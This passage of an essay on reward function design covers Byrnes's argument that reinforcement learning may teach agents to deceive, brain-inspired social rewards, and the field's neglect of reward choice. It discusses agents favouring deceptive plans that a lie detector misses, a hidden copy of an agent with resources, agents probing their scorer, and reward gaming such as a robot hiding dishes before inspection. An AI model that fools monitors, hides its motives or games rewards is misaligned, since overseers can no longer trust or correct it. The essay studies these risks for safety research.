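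In 2023, Byrnes himself suggested relying much less on reward by finding a concept such as human flourishing inside an AI and directly marking it as desirable. He has since become more pessimistic about that plan because concepts change as an AI learns. He still considers the reward function by far the most important place to intervene in the kind of AI he studies.

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents need not come to want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, much as someone who learns to cook by being praised may come to love cooking rather than praise. Byrnes replies that his own argument doesn't require the agent to want reward. An agent that wanted to write a great scientific paper for its own sake could still benefit from a secret copy of itself with money and computers.

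Turner's point does weaken another step in Byrnes's argument. If training strengthens particular habits, an agent that gets away with false reports might learn to make them without acquiring a general desire to break rules. However, more varied training may make general motives more likely. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which such training favours agents that reason about how to get reward, because this reasoning helps in every task, while a habit suited to one task helps only in that task. In the model, with enough variety, this reasoning comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

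Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motives like reward-seeking are starting to appear in AI systems, but warns that several similar motives are at least as plausible and pose different risks. The OpenAI agents' apparent interest in their scorer during the July 2026 attack is consistent with such motives, but a single incident cannot show which one the agents had.

### Language models

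Language models are a harder case for Byrnes's argument because they start by imitating people. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text that a person wrote, and it then produces text in the same way. Byrnes agrees that this gives current models many human dispositions, and he thinks a model's kind behavior is some evidence that it isn't pretending. He also thinks that training on human feedback has mostly made models more polite and relevant, not more capable. In his view, the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage from faulty rewards.

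Byrnes says his argument would apply to language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he did not think was true in 2025. He expects training on automatically checked tasks to dilute the good effects of pretraining, and points out that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. Khursheed and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since rewarding models for breaking a constitution weakened their principles without removing them entirely.

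One reader of Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that Claude, Anthropic's language model, already reasons about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from its training. The reader also argued that much of human morality comes from culture, which a model can learn, rather than from inborn social drives. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection in the post, arguing that strange scenarios are not truly new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

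Byrnes also agrees with Silver and Sutton that language models will not be central to AI capable of running the world without people. Results from 2026 make this premise less certain. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best model scored about 0.5% in March, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. Open-ended work remains harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

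If language models reach general intelligence, Byrnes's argument could still apply to them, depending on how much of their ability and motivation comes from reinforcement learning. A model that gained most of its planning ability that way would meet his condition, even if it began by imitating people. His argument would apply much less to a model that relied mainly on pretraining, because such a model would be more likely to keep human dispositions.

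### Rewarding what the agent thinks

One way to make a reward function depend on an agent's motives is to have a program examine the agent's internal activity, or its written reasoning, and penalise signs of an intention to deceive. Byrnes thinks that some reward of this kind is necessary for safe reinforcement learning in very capable agents, but not sufficient. He regards curiosity, for example, as an internal reward that makes safety harder.

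*Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) suggests giving different parts of an agent different rewards, using the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of the bird's brain that controls the song needs a higher reward for singing well. The part that decides whether to practise needs a higher reward for practising when the song is bad, since that is when practice is most useful. Similarly, an AI that designs solar panels could have one reward for planning the design and another for talking about it honestly. With a single reward for both, the AI might say whatever helped it finish the panel.

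The signals that detect a problem also need protection from the reward. In another example from the same post, a camper named Ned wakes up to find a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain then changed in whatever ways made this unpleasant experience less likely, he might go camping less often, but he might also stop opening his eyes when he heard a noise, or stop recognising spiders.

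Training an AI against a lie detector carries a similar risk. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of an agent's deceptive plans, and the agent loses reward each time one is detected. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up deception or by forming only plans that the detector misses. In the reporting example, an honest agent earns 0 and an agent with undetected deceptive plans earns 0.2, so training would favour undetected deception. A reader of Byrnes's July post objected that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it could learn to fake good behaviour. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his pessimistic argument also applies to some rewards for internal states.

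Agents may find it harder to hide their thoughts than their actions, particularly if they don't know how the detector works or can't control the activity it measures. Byrnes suggested installing and checking good motives before an agent can undermine the inspection tools. He hoped designers could shorten or eliminate the dangerous period when the agent can undermine the inspection but does not yet understand and agree with it.

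Developers can also use a detector only to monitor an agent and keep the detector's output out of the reward. Training then does not directly teach the agent to fool the detector, and the developers keep an independent warning of hidden motives. But if they change the reward and retrain after each warning until the warnings stop, they may still select an agent whose hidden motives the detector misses. OpenAI (September 2026) hides its models' written reasoning from the graders that score them, partly because rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning could teach models to hide what they are doing.

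## What the brain's reward system might teach designers

Byrnes argues that evolution has produced a reward function that often makes people care about each other. Most people come to feel for a friend in trouble and to follow rules when nobody is watching, at least some of the time. Nobody has written a reward function that makes a machine care about people, but Byrnes treats humans as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible without showing how to build it.

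The argument depends on the assumptions that the brain has something like a reward function and that innate rewards explain a good part of human kindness. Researchers dispute both.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out close to random, and over a lifetime it builds up a model of the world and a sense of which plans are good. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its wiring, and it contains the innate drives that act as the reward function.

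Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, adopts this division in an essay for Asterisk and describes the steering part as a teacher that evolution built into the same brain as the learner. A reward for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach an animal anything, so the steering part rewards intermediate things such as warmth, play and exploration. As in the optimal reward problem, the best reward to learn from differs from the measure of success. The rewards also differ between species. Beavers might be rewarded for picking up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns. Marblestone thinks this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

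### Reward as relief from a bodily need

The simplest innate rewards require only a measurement of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model them mathematically. The body has a preferred level for each internal quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from those levels, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

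r = D(before) − D(after).

For simplicity, let D be the square of the distance from the preferred level, and suppose a meal supplies 2 units of energy. An animal that is 5 units short gets a reward of 25 − 9 = 16 from the meal. One that is 2 units short gets 4 − 0 = 4, and one that is already full gets 0 − 4 = −4. The same meal can therefore be rewarding or unpleasant, depending on the animal's state.

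With a discount factor γ, the return works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal can't change D₀, so it maximises its return by keeping its needs small from then on. It gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy the next meal more. If it is 3 units short, goes hungry until it is 5 short and then eats, it gets −16 followed by 16, which is worth −16 + 0.9 × 16 = −1.6 when γ is 0.9.

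The formula looks like potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, but it leaves out the discount factor γ. Without γ, the rewards cancel only partly, and the remainder is the animal's goal.

This model suits hunger, thirst and temperature. Sympathy is harder to explain, because a friend's broken leg does not move any quantity in one's own body away from its preferred level.

### From seeing a spider to hearing about one

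Social rewards seem to depend on concepts that the steering part does not have. Marblestone gives the example of the shame he would feel if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Evolution could not have prepared a circuit for "scientist", and the cells that represent this concept in his cortex came to do so only through learning. Connecting fixed instincts to learned concepts is a version of what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem.

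Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a post from 2024 that he has since turned into a preprint (the latest version dates from May 2026). He starts with spiders because they involve fewer steps than people:

1. The steering part has crude senses of its own. A region of the brainstem called the superior colliculus probably contains a circuit that responds to small things that skitter. It will sometimes respond to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that keeps still.
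2. When this detector fires, it causes a jolt of alarm, which is unpleasant, and draws the person's eyes and attention to the spider.
3. A predictor in the learning part, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to anticipate the alarm. Its inputs come from the cortex, so it can use the learned concept of a spider as well as the sight of one.
4. The predictor's output can itself set off the alarm. If someone says "there's a spider behind you", the detector sees nothing, but the concept of a spider becomes active, the predictor fires, and the person feels alarmed.

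A thought alone can therefore bring punishment or, through the same mechanism, reward. For example, someone might realise that a puzzling remark made an hour ago was a compliment, and find that rewarding.

An ordinary value function would not have this effect for long. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes supposes that only the sight of a spider brings punishment, so someone who sees a spider can stop the punishment by closing their eyes. The value function may at first treat an unseen spider as bad because it resembles a visible one, but it learns that unseen spiders are fine when no punishment follows. The predictor avoids this because it contributes to the reward itself, not just to the estimate of future reward.

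The predictor has to stop learning at certain times for this to work. Suppose its output starts at zero and each update moves it halfway to the correct answer, which is 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise. After three sightings, the output for "spider" is 0.875. If the predictor also learned from conversations about spiders, when the detector is silent, three conversations would bring the output down to about 0.11. Byrnes therefore suggests that the brain sets the learning rate to zero, or nearly so, unless the person is paying attention to what is in front of them, so the predictor still responds to thoughts about spiders without learning from them.

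The shift of attention in step 2 also matters because, without it, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might learn to feel alarmed by the singer.

### Sympathy

Byrnes applies the same mechanism to thoughts about other people. He thinks the steering part has innate detectors for faces, voices and human ways of moving, which all switch on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of a person". A predictor learns to anticipate this signal, so the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.

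This predictor should learn only when the senses detect a person. If it also learned when nobody was there, every thought about an absent friend would teach it that absent friends are not people. If each lesson moved its output a tenth of the way to zero, 20 such thoughts would reduce it from 1 to 0.12. People would then learn that they could harm someone out of sight without feeling bad. Byrnes believes that the pause in learning helps to explain why most people would refuse to press a button that hurt aliens in an unreachable part of the universe, even if it benefited them and nobody could ever find out.

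The steering part also needs information about how the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that a second predictor learns from a person's own experience to connect the concept of a feeling with the feeling itself. When the person signal switches on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any concept of a feeling active at that moment probably refers to the person in view, so the predictor's output indicates how that person seems to feel. The predictor also has to stop learning during that moment, because a friend's pain would otherwise weaken the learned link between the concept of pain and real pain.

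The last step turns the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. In simplified form, it is

reward = friendship × stakes × apparent pleasure.

Friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the stakes are higher for people who can greatly affect one's life. If a neighbour with friendship and stakes both at 1 seems unhappy, with pleasure at −2, the reward is −2, which gives a reason to help. For an equally unhappy but well-liked boss with stakes of 3, the reward is −6. For an equally unhappy enemy with friendship at −1 and stakes of 1, the reward is 2, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune.

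This reward function can be hacked like any other. Helping a suffering friend stops the punishment, but so does looking away. Byrnes lists other ways to stop it, such as seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or deciding that they are really fine. He finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away, and thinks the wish for approval is part of the reason. People can also feel sympathy for things that may feel nothing, such as teddy bears. Because sympathy responds to people's happiness and not to what they want, it gives some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink.

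### The wish for approval

Byrnes at first expected the desire to be liked to need a separate circuit, but he now thinks the sympathy circuit is enough. Some of the strongest triggers for the person signal, such as eye contact or a greeting, occur when the other person is thinking about the recipient. If the other person looks pleased at that moment, she is probably pleased with the recipient. The recipient therefore learns to want her to feel good about him in particular, as well as to feel good in general.

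The balance between seeking approval and feeling compassion could differ from person to person. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices a voice across the room would mostly learn to seek approval, while someone who often reacts to people who are not looking at them would learn more compassion.

The circuit's dependence on stakes also implies that people want approval most from those who matter to them. Byrnes says his nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but didn't care about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

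Byrnes thinks people imagine how they look to others many times a day and get a small reward each time the picture is favourable, which they experience as pride. Someone whose friends admire honesty can therefore feel good about telling the truth even when nobody is there to notice. By contrast, Byrnes expects a robot whose programmer secretly rewards it for following rules to learn only a desire to be noticed following them.

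### What experiments have found

Experiments support parts of this account, mostly in animals. Marblestone and Byrnes cite these:

| Animal | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types | Evolution put a lot of detail into the steering part |
| Mouse | A circuit in the hypothalamus makes isolation unpleasant and increases contact on reunion | Some social drives have their own circuits |
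| Mouse | Other cells in the hypothalamus combine an internal drive with social contact to control mating | The same |
| Rat | Rats free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it | Helping depends on the relationship |
| Songbird | Dopamine cells respond to how closely a note matches a remembered song, and do so less when the bird sings to a mate | The brain can compute a reward from something it has learned |
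| Fruit fly | About 20 kinds of dopamine cell send signals to different compartments of a learning centre | A brain can have many separate teaching signals |

The songbird result is the most directly relevant to using learned information in rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its brain then scores its own singing against that memory. A fixed detector could not do this, because each tutor's song is different. The result does not show that the bird's brain does the scoring the way Byrnes proposes.

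The study of isolated mice, from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, fits the homeostatic model well. Company seems to act like food, since mice seek it more after going without it. But mice could need company without caring about their companion's welfare. The rat experiments come closer to showing concern, although Byrnes admits that a simpler mechanism could explain them. Rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

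The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they saw somebody else help. This suggests that the infants cared about the relief of the person being helped, not only about being the helper. However, pupil size is an indirect measure that reflects attention, and it cannot show which brain circuit was responsible.

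No experiment has yet tested the central parts of the proposal. Byrnes guesses that the person signal comes from the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, but he has no particular evidence for this location. As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that distinguish friends from enemies, and the brief withdrawal of attention from one's own body is also a conjecture. He is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about the specific circuit for sympathy and approval. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Patel, Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment.

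Everyday experience is only a weak test of the theory. One reader of *Social drives 1* listed apparent counterexamples, including envy of a friend's success, compassion for a wounded enemy, and guilt over something nobody will discover. Byrnes replied that he thinks envy is frustrated craving and not a social drive, that an enemy can briefly feel like a friend when one attends to his wounds, and that guilty people still half expect discovery. The reader objected that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the theory as he went along, and proposed tests such as measuring facial muscles while people switch between admiring and condemning a rival.

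Byrnes doubted that such psychology experiments would settle anything, because he could easily explain either result. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but also a weakness of the theory in its present form. A better test would be to find the brainstem's face detector, trace its connections and check whether any of the cells they reach also respond to voices and touch. A full wiring map of the brain would make this much easier.

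### Does the brain do reinforcement learning?

Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist who has debated this with Byrnes, objects to the term "reinforcement learning" for two reasons. It suggests that reward is something in the environment, such as cheese, but any reward signal must arise inside the brain. It also suggests that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards, which may be false.

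Byrnes agrees with the first point and defines reward as a signal in the brain. On the second, he uses the term more broadly, as psychologists did before computer scientists adopted it, to mean any learning in which good results make an action more likely. That definition would cover almost every animal. In experiments that followed work on headless cockroaches, researchers shocked a detached leg whenever it straightened far enough to touch salt water. They shocked a second leg at the same moments, whatever its position. The first leg later stayed bent significantly more often than the second.

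A broad definition of reinforcement learning makes the claim that people learn this way safer but less informative. If a cockroach's leg also learns by reinforcement, then learning this way cannot explain why people are kind. The existence proof works only if human kindness depends on specific innate signals that a programmer could imitate, whether or not the brain maximises any particular sum of rewards.

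### Upbringing and uneven kindness

Other researchers give more weight to what people learn from those around them. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, argues that upbringing shapes the moral sense, and that changing norms of child-rearing may be altering it. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules, and offers an alternative based on cultural evolution.

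If they are right, a designer who copied the brain's rewards into a machine would also have to supply something like a childhood or a culture. Byrnes's account leaves room for this, since people learn from experience both the concepts that trigger sympathy and whose approval matters. But he prefers to explain personality differences between adults in the same culture by the strength of their innate drives, mainly because of research on heredity. For example, he thinks sociopaths have very weak rewards for sympathy and approval. If so, changing the strength of a few signals can remove most of the kindness that the existence proof relies on.

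A reader of Byrnes's work rejected the premise, arguing that people behave like ruthless seekers of power and seem otherwise only to those with a naive idea of how to get it. Byrnes's own list of ways to switch off sympathy shows that cruelty and indifference are common. His argument requires only that some people are sincerely kind some of the time, but a designer of a very powerful machine would want much more than occasional kindness from it.

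### A machine with other powers

People also live under limits that may keep them kind. They die, they depend on others for food and protection, and they can't easily rewrite their own minds or fool everyone they meet. One reader asked whether anyone would trust a good person who took a pill that made them superintelligent and immortal. Another pointed out that wanting approval works well in people partly because others are hard to deceive.

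Byrnes has strong concerns of this kind about giving a machine the human desire for approval, but no proof that it would fail. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. He adds that if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, this theory of the brain will have little to offer AI safety.

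Developers are also unlikely to arrive at such rewards by accident. According to Byrnes, an ideally rational agent could get every selfish benefit of wanting approval by pretending to want it whenever that was useful. Making a machine more capable therefore does not ensure that it will care what people think of it.

A designer who copied the proposed mechanism would need a detector for people, a predictor that learned only when the detector fired, and a reward that depended on the predictor's output. The designer would then have to set the strength of each drive. Byrnes believes that people suffer psychologically when almost any drive is extremely strong or weak, and he wouldn't know how to find the right settings for a machine without trial and error. Tests could also mislead the designer, because an AI that seemed compassionate in them might care about other AIs and not about people.

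## Why the field has studied maximising rewards more than choosing them

Engineers and safety researchers have both complained that reinforcement learning research focuses much more on how to maximise a reward than on which reward to maximise. They often merge two claims for which the evidence is quite different: that researchers neglect reward design in general, and that almost nobody studies which rewards would make a powerful agent care about people.

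### What textbooks and researchers report

The only numerical evidence comes from Knox and colleagues, who found that Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook, has just four paragraphs on designing a reward for a task with no known measure of performance. The count is narrow because their article is mainly about rewards that people write by hand and largely leaves aside shaping and learned rewards. The textbook still calls designing a reward signal a critical part of any application, in a passage that Mathewson quotes.

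In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the other 299½ pages on how to maximise it. This is a rough impression, and some teaching material gives reward design more space. *Rewards*, a short chapter in the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is entirely about reward design and ends with guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has a section on reward functions. Hahsler's *Reward Engineering* is a university lecture on the subject that supplements Sutton and Barto with other sources.

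Researchers who were not complaining about this imbalance have described it too. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), a DeepMind group that included Sutton, remark in passing that the central question throughout the field is how to learn to maximise reward effectively.

The field has probably studied maximising rewards more than choosing them, but the size of the imbalance is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a count of papers, textbook pages or conference sessions that compares the two.

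Byrnes reports a similar imbalance in NeuroAI, which connects neuroscience with artificial intelligence. He says most of this research is about how the cortex, basal ganglia and other brain areas learn from rewards, and that "approximately nobody" in the field cares about the reward function itself. He gives no figures for this either. Neuroscientists do study innate drives, as the experiments on isolated mice show, so his claim can only be about researchers who want to apply the results to AI.

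### Tasks that come with a reward

The usual definition of a reinforcement learning problem includes the reward function, along with the states, actions and rules by which the environment changes, so work on solving the problem begins after somebody has chosen the reward. A designer who replaces the corridor's reward of 1 at the goal with −1 for every step still wants the agent to walk to the goal, but has formally posed a different problem.

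Standard test environments reinforce this habit. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. The original program includes a reward in its code, and the current version in Gymnasium, a collection of such environments, has a similar one. In both, the agent does better the longer the pole stays up. A researcher who downloads the task gets the reward with it. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), research environments typically have predefined rewards, while in many real applications the reward is missing or hard to specify. Mathewson makes the same point by contrasting these environments, which people program, with the world, which they don't.

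A fixed reward also lets researchers compare algorithms. Suppose one team trains an agent in the corridor with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ at 0.9, and another team uses −1 per step with no discounting. Both agents learn the shortest path, but one team reports a return of 0.729 and the other −4, and readers cannot tell from these numbers which algorithm is better. Mathewson acknowledges this advantage of putting the reward in the environment. If each agent computed its own reward, researchers could no longer compare agents by their returns.

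However, researchers can fairly compare agents that learn from different rewards, as long as they score them all the same way. Singh and colleagues did this when they judged every candidate reward by the same fitness function. The need for comparison therefore explains why researchers hold the reward fixed, but it is a weak reason to ignore where the reward comes from.

Mathewson also describes objections that he has heard from other researchers:

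- Some say that they study algorithms, which should work with any reward. He asks how anyone could know that, when the only successes involve rewards that the researchers designed themselves.
- Some prefer to begin with simple tasks and simple rewards. He thinks toy problems distract from the hard part, which is satisfying human preferences in the real world.
- Some point out that nobody asks where the labels in supervised learning come from. He answers that people do ask, and that researchers there publish "dataset cards" describing their data.
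- Some say that designing rewards is "not our problem". He asks whose problem it is, if not that of the people who train the agents.

He doesn't name these researchers or say how many there were, so his account shows that such attitudes exist but not how common they are.

### Judging a reward, and doing without a judgement

A researcher can show that a new learning algorithm is better by reporting a higher score, but there has been no equivalent way to show that a new reward function is better. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward function serves the people it affects, and no formal description of how designers usually judge one. Ibrahim and colleagues list the difficulty of evaluating a reward among the general pitfalls of reward design.

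The lack of a way to measure how good a reward is explained this imbalance better in 2023 than it does now. Designers can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check a reward against a person's ranking of example runs, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides a common test for automatic methods. But these tools still need a person's ranking or an existing score. Nine of the 12 methods that the 2026 comparison classifies by source of feedback use the benchmark's own score during the search. So even much of the research on choosing rewards starts from a measure of success that someone else supplied.

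Designers have managed without a better measure because trial and error produces publishable results. Every driving paper Knox and colleagues reviewed had appeared at a respected venue, including those whose reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked. Sony's racing agent beat champion drivers after its developers repeatedly watched it drive and changed its reward. Mathewson quotes them as saying they "spent a lot of time" working out what to change.

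Mathewson cites a 2007 paper by Kenji Doya that already described reward design as taking a lot of trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of practitioners reported using trial and error to design their latest reward. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", a joke about gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks.

Trial and error also leaves little record for other researchers to study. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the driving papers they checked left out details of even the final problem, and a reader who sees a successful agent can't tell how many earlier rewards failed.

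### "Reward is enough"

Another reason for neglecting the choice of reward is the more ambitious claim that it makes little difference. Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. On this view, the complexity of the environment produces the abilities, so a simple reward is enough for an agent to develop them.

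Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, invent new machinery, persuade people to help and set up a corporation. They conclude that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the nature of the reward signal. They present this as a conjecture and don't guarantee how fast an agent would learn. Their practical evidence is narrower successes such as AlphaZero.

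If Silver and colleagues are right, a researcher whose aim is general intelligence has little reason to worry about the reward, but a researcher who has to live with the resulting agent has every reason to. The pebble agent would be highly capable, but its reward would take no account of the people it persuaded or the beaches it quarried. Silver and colleagues say that the ability to produce intelligence may often be independent of the goal, so their argument does not support using just any reward for an agent that people want to use. Byrnes could accept all of their argument and still regard the choice of reward as urgent.

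Measuring a simple goal can be hard too. Silver and colleagues' other main example is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and a footnote suggests that people might judge cleanliness by occasional inspection. A robot that hid the dirty dishes before each inspection would then get the highest reward.

*Reward is enough* appeared in 2021, long after the standard textbook, so it can't have caused the imbalance, but it may express an attitude that was already common. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar line of thought through older ideas. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Anyone who accepts both this definition and Sutton's reward hypothesis can conclude that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI, and so overlook the question of which goals to give it.

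Critics replied quickly, but they mostly questioned whether maximising one reward is the right approach, rather than what the rewards should be. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that a single number cannot deal adequately with conflicting objectives and makes harmful outcomes much more likely, and it recommends a separate reward for each objective. Separate totals for deliveries and complaints would help with the courier robot that must keep its average complaints under a limit. Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but no set of weights expresses the courier's limit. A 2022 preprint called *Reward is not enough*, unrelated to the post about the young songbird, rejects reward maximisation altogether as a framework for studying intelligence.

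Another widespread view is that people should not design rewards by hand. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that building human ideas into AI systems fails in the long run, and that general methods which exploit more computing power win. Someone who accepts this might expect a larger system to soon make careful work on a reward function obsolete. Mathewson, drawing on the same essay, agrees that researchers should stop writing rewards by hand, but for that reason he wants much more research on where else rewards could come from, such as large collections of human judgements.

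Searches by language models often find better training rewards than people write, which gives some support to the lesson. But according to the 2026 comparison, stronger language models may widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless the objective includes naturalness.

### The growth of reward research

The strongest evidence against the complaint that reward design is understudied is the amount of work on it since about 2023. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes extracting rewards from various kinds of feedback as "a significant portion of modern RL research". *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says that Eureka and similar systems inspired a large body of work on rewards written by language models, and its software implements 14 published methods with more than 300 adjustable choices. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reviews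 rewards for tasks such as writing, repairing and testing code, and treats their design as a research problem in its own right.

In some areas, the reward now varies more than the learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) covers language models that search for information and write up the results. Of nine such systems that it tabulates, eight use the common training algorithms PPO or GRPO, or a variant of one of them, but the nine have eight different combinations of rewards. Most reward a correct outcome and a proper format, and add a reward of their own, such as one for searching only when necessary or for finding new information without repetition.

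These surveys show growth, but they don't measure the balance between the two kinds of research. Ibrahim and colleagues searched mainly for experimental work on reward shaping in control systems, so their 55 papers from 1999 to 2024 leave out most of the research on language models and a good deal of theory. They attribute the small total partly to how recent the topic is. Their survey and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* both claim to fill a gap left by earlier reviews, which suggests that researchers had studied parts of the subject but had rarely treated it as a whole.

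Researchers also still report their reward designs inconsistently. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* calls for them to describe these designs explicitly. It excludes papers that use a standard or implicit reward without analysing it, so researchers evidently still publish such papers.

If researchers neglected rewards mainly because their tasks came with scores, they should pay more attention to rewards when a task has no score. This happened with language models, whose developers had to build reward models, checkers and rubrics and then study how these fail. The growth in research on rewards is only a rough test of this explanation, because language models also brought money and researchers into reinforcement learning generally. Still, it fits this explanation better than the idea that researchers find reward design uninteresting.

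### General neglect and a neglected question

The claim that researchers neglect reward design in general fairly described the standard textbook, and it is still partly true of rewards that people write by hand. It is out of date as a description of research in 2026, because researchers now publish many methods for learning, generating and testing rewards, and companies depend on them.

The claim that almost nobody studies which rewards would make a powerful agent care about people holds up better, though it too rests on impressions. Byrnes supports it with three examples, which cannot establish what most researchers do. He criticises the proposals by Silver and Sutton and by LeCun, and a related account of the "old brain" by Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *A Thousand Brains*, as cursory and flawed. He adds that these are good by the field's standards, because most researchers in reinforcement learning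 and NeuroAI have no proposal at all.

There are exceptions, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Khursheed and colleagues' test of an added reward for following a constitution. One reader of Byrnes's call pointed out that developers already train language models on rewards based on written principles, with another model as the judge, but agreed that there was no field of reward function design for language models. In his view, most alignment research examines the results of a few existing training methods, and hardly anyone compares how different reward functions affect a model's alignment.

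Recent surveys are consistent with this. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* organises its subject around where a reward comes from, what drives the agent's learning, and how to learn a reward from feedback. Systems for searching, coding and controlling robots mostly use rewards for doing a task well. A large literature on such rewards can grow for years with little work on which goals the agent will pursue once it is capable enough to ignore its trainers.

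The reasons for the general imbalance apply more strongly to this question. No benchmark scores how much an agent cares about people. Developers improved the rewards for helpful answers partly because people could read two answers and say which was better, but people can't compare two agents' motives in this way. Trial and error has no record of success here, since nobody has yet built the kind of agent that Byrnes is worried about. An agent able to hide its motives could also make a bad reward look like a good one.

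## What a research programme on reward design would need

A laboratory could begin part of this work with a few thousand dollars, but other parts would take years. Test tasks, an agreed score and reporting rules would help anyone who designs rewards. Designing rewards for very capable agents also needs new theory, rewards that use an agent's internal state, data on the brain, and long trials of agents in unfamiliar settings.

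### Test tasks without a reward

Most standard tasks come with a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closest to removing it. The language model that designs the rewards is given a description of each task and information about the environment, but the task's own reward is hidden from the model. That reward still determines the final score for most tasks, and simple cheats can exploit it. The researchers also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate.

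Each task in a better set would consist of an environment and a plain description, with no numerical reward, and a panel of people would judge the trained agents. The set should extend beyond robotics and include goals that a simple sum expresses badly, such as the courier's limit on average complaints. Before releasing the tasks, the organisers could pay people to write short programs that cheat at them. The tasks would be ready when panels of new judges consistently ranked these programs below honest attempts.

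### A score that people agree on

Existing measures compare a reward function either with the true reward, which a new task lacks, or with a person's ranking of example runs. But people's judgements differ. In the same 2026 comparison, two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether an agent had completed its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. The raters were highly confident in all 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 of which were the lowest possible, but in fewer than half of those for robots that care for patients.

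A useful score would report separately whether the agent completed the task and how it did so, and would show how much the judges agreed on each. Judges also need to see what they are rating. In one study, a vision-language model rated video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when people inspected the clips. Measurements of force and speed would help both human and automatic judges.

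Researchers would test such a score by computing it before training, then checking whether it predicted a new panel's verdict on the trained agents. The check should use tasks and learning algorithms that were not used to develop the score.

### Reporting rules

Knox and colleagues found that most of the driving papers they examined closely left out part of the problem, such as the discount factor. Booth and colleagues explain that how a reward was tuned can also mislead readers. Researchers often remove one component of an algorithm to see whether performance drops. If they tuned the reward for the complete algorithm, performance may drop only because the reward doesn't suit the reduced one.

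A published reward should come with its code, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Researchers should also say which algorithm they used while tuning, how many rewards they discarded, and how the final one performs with a second algorithm.

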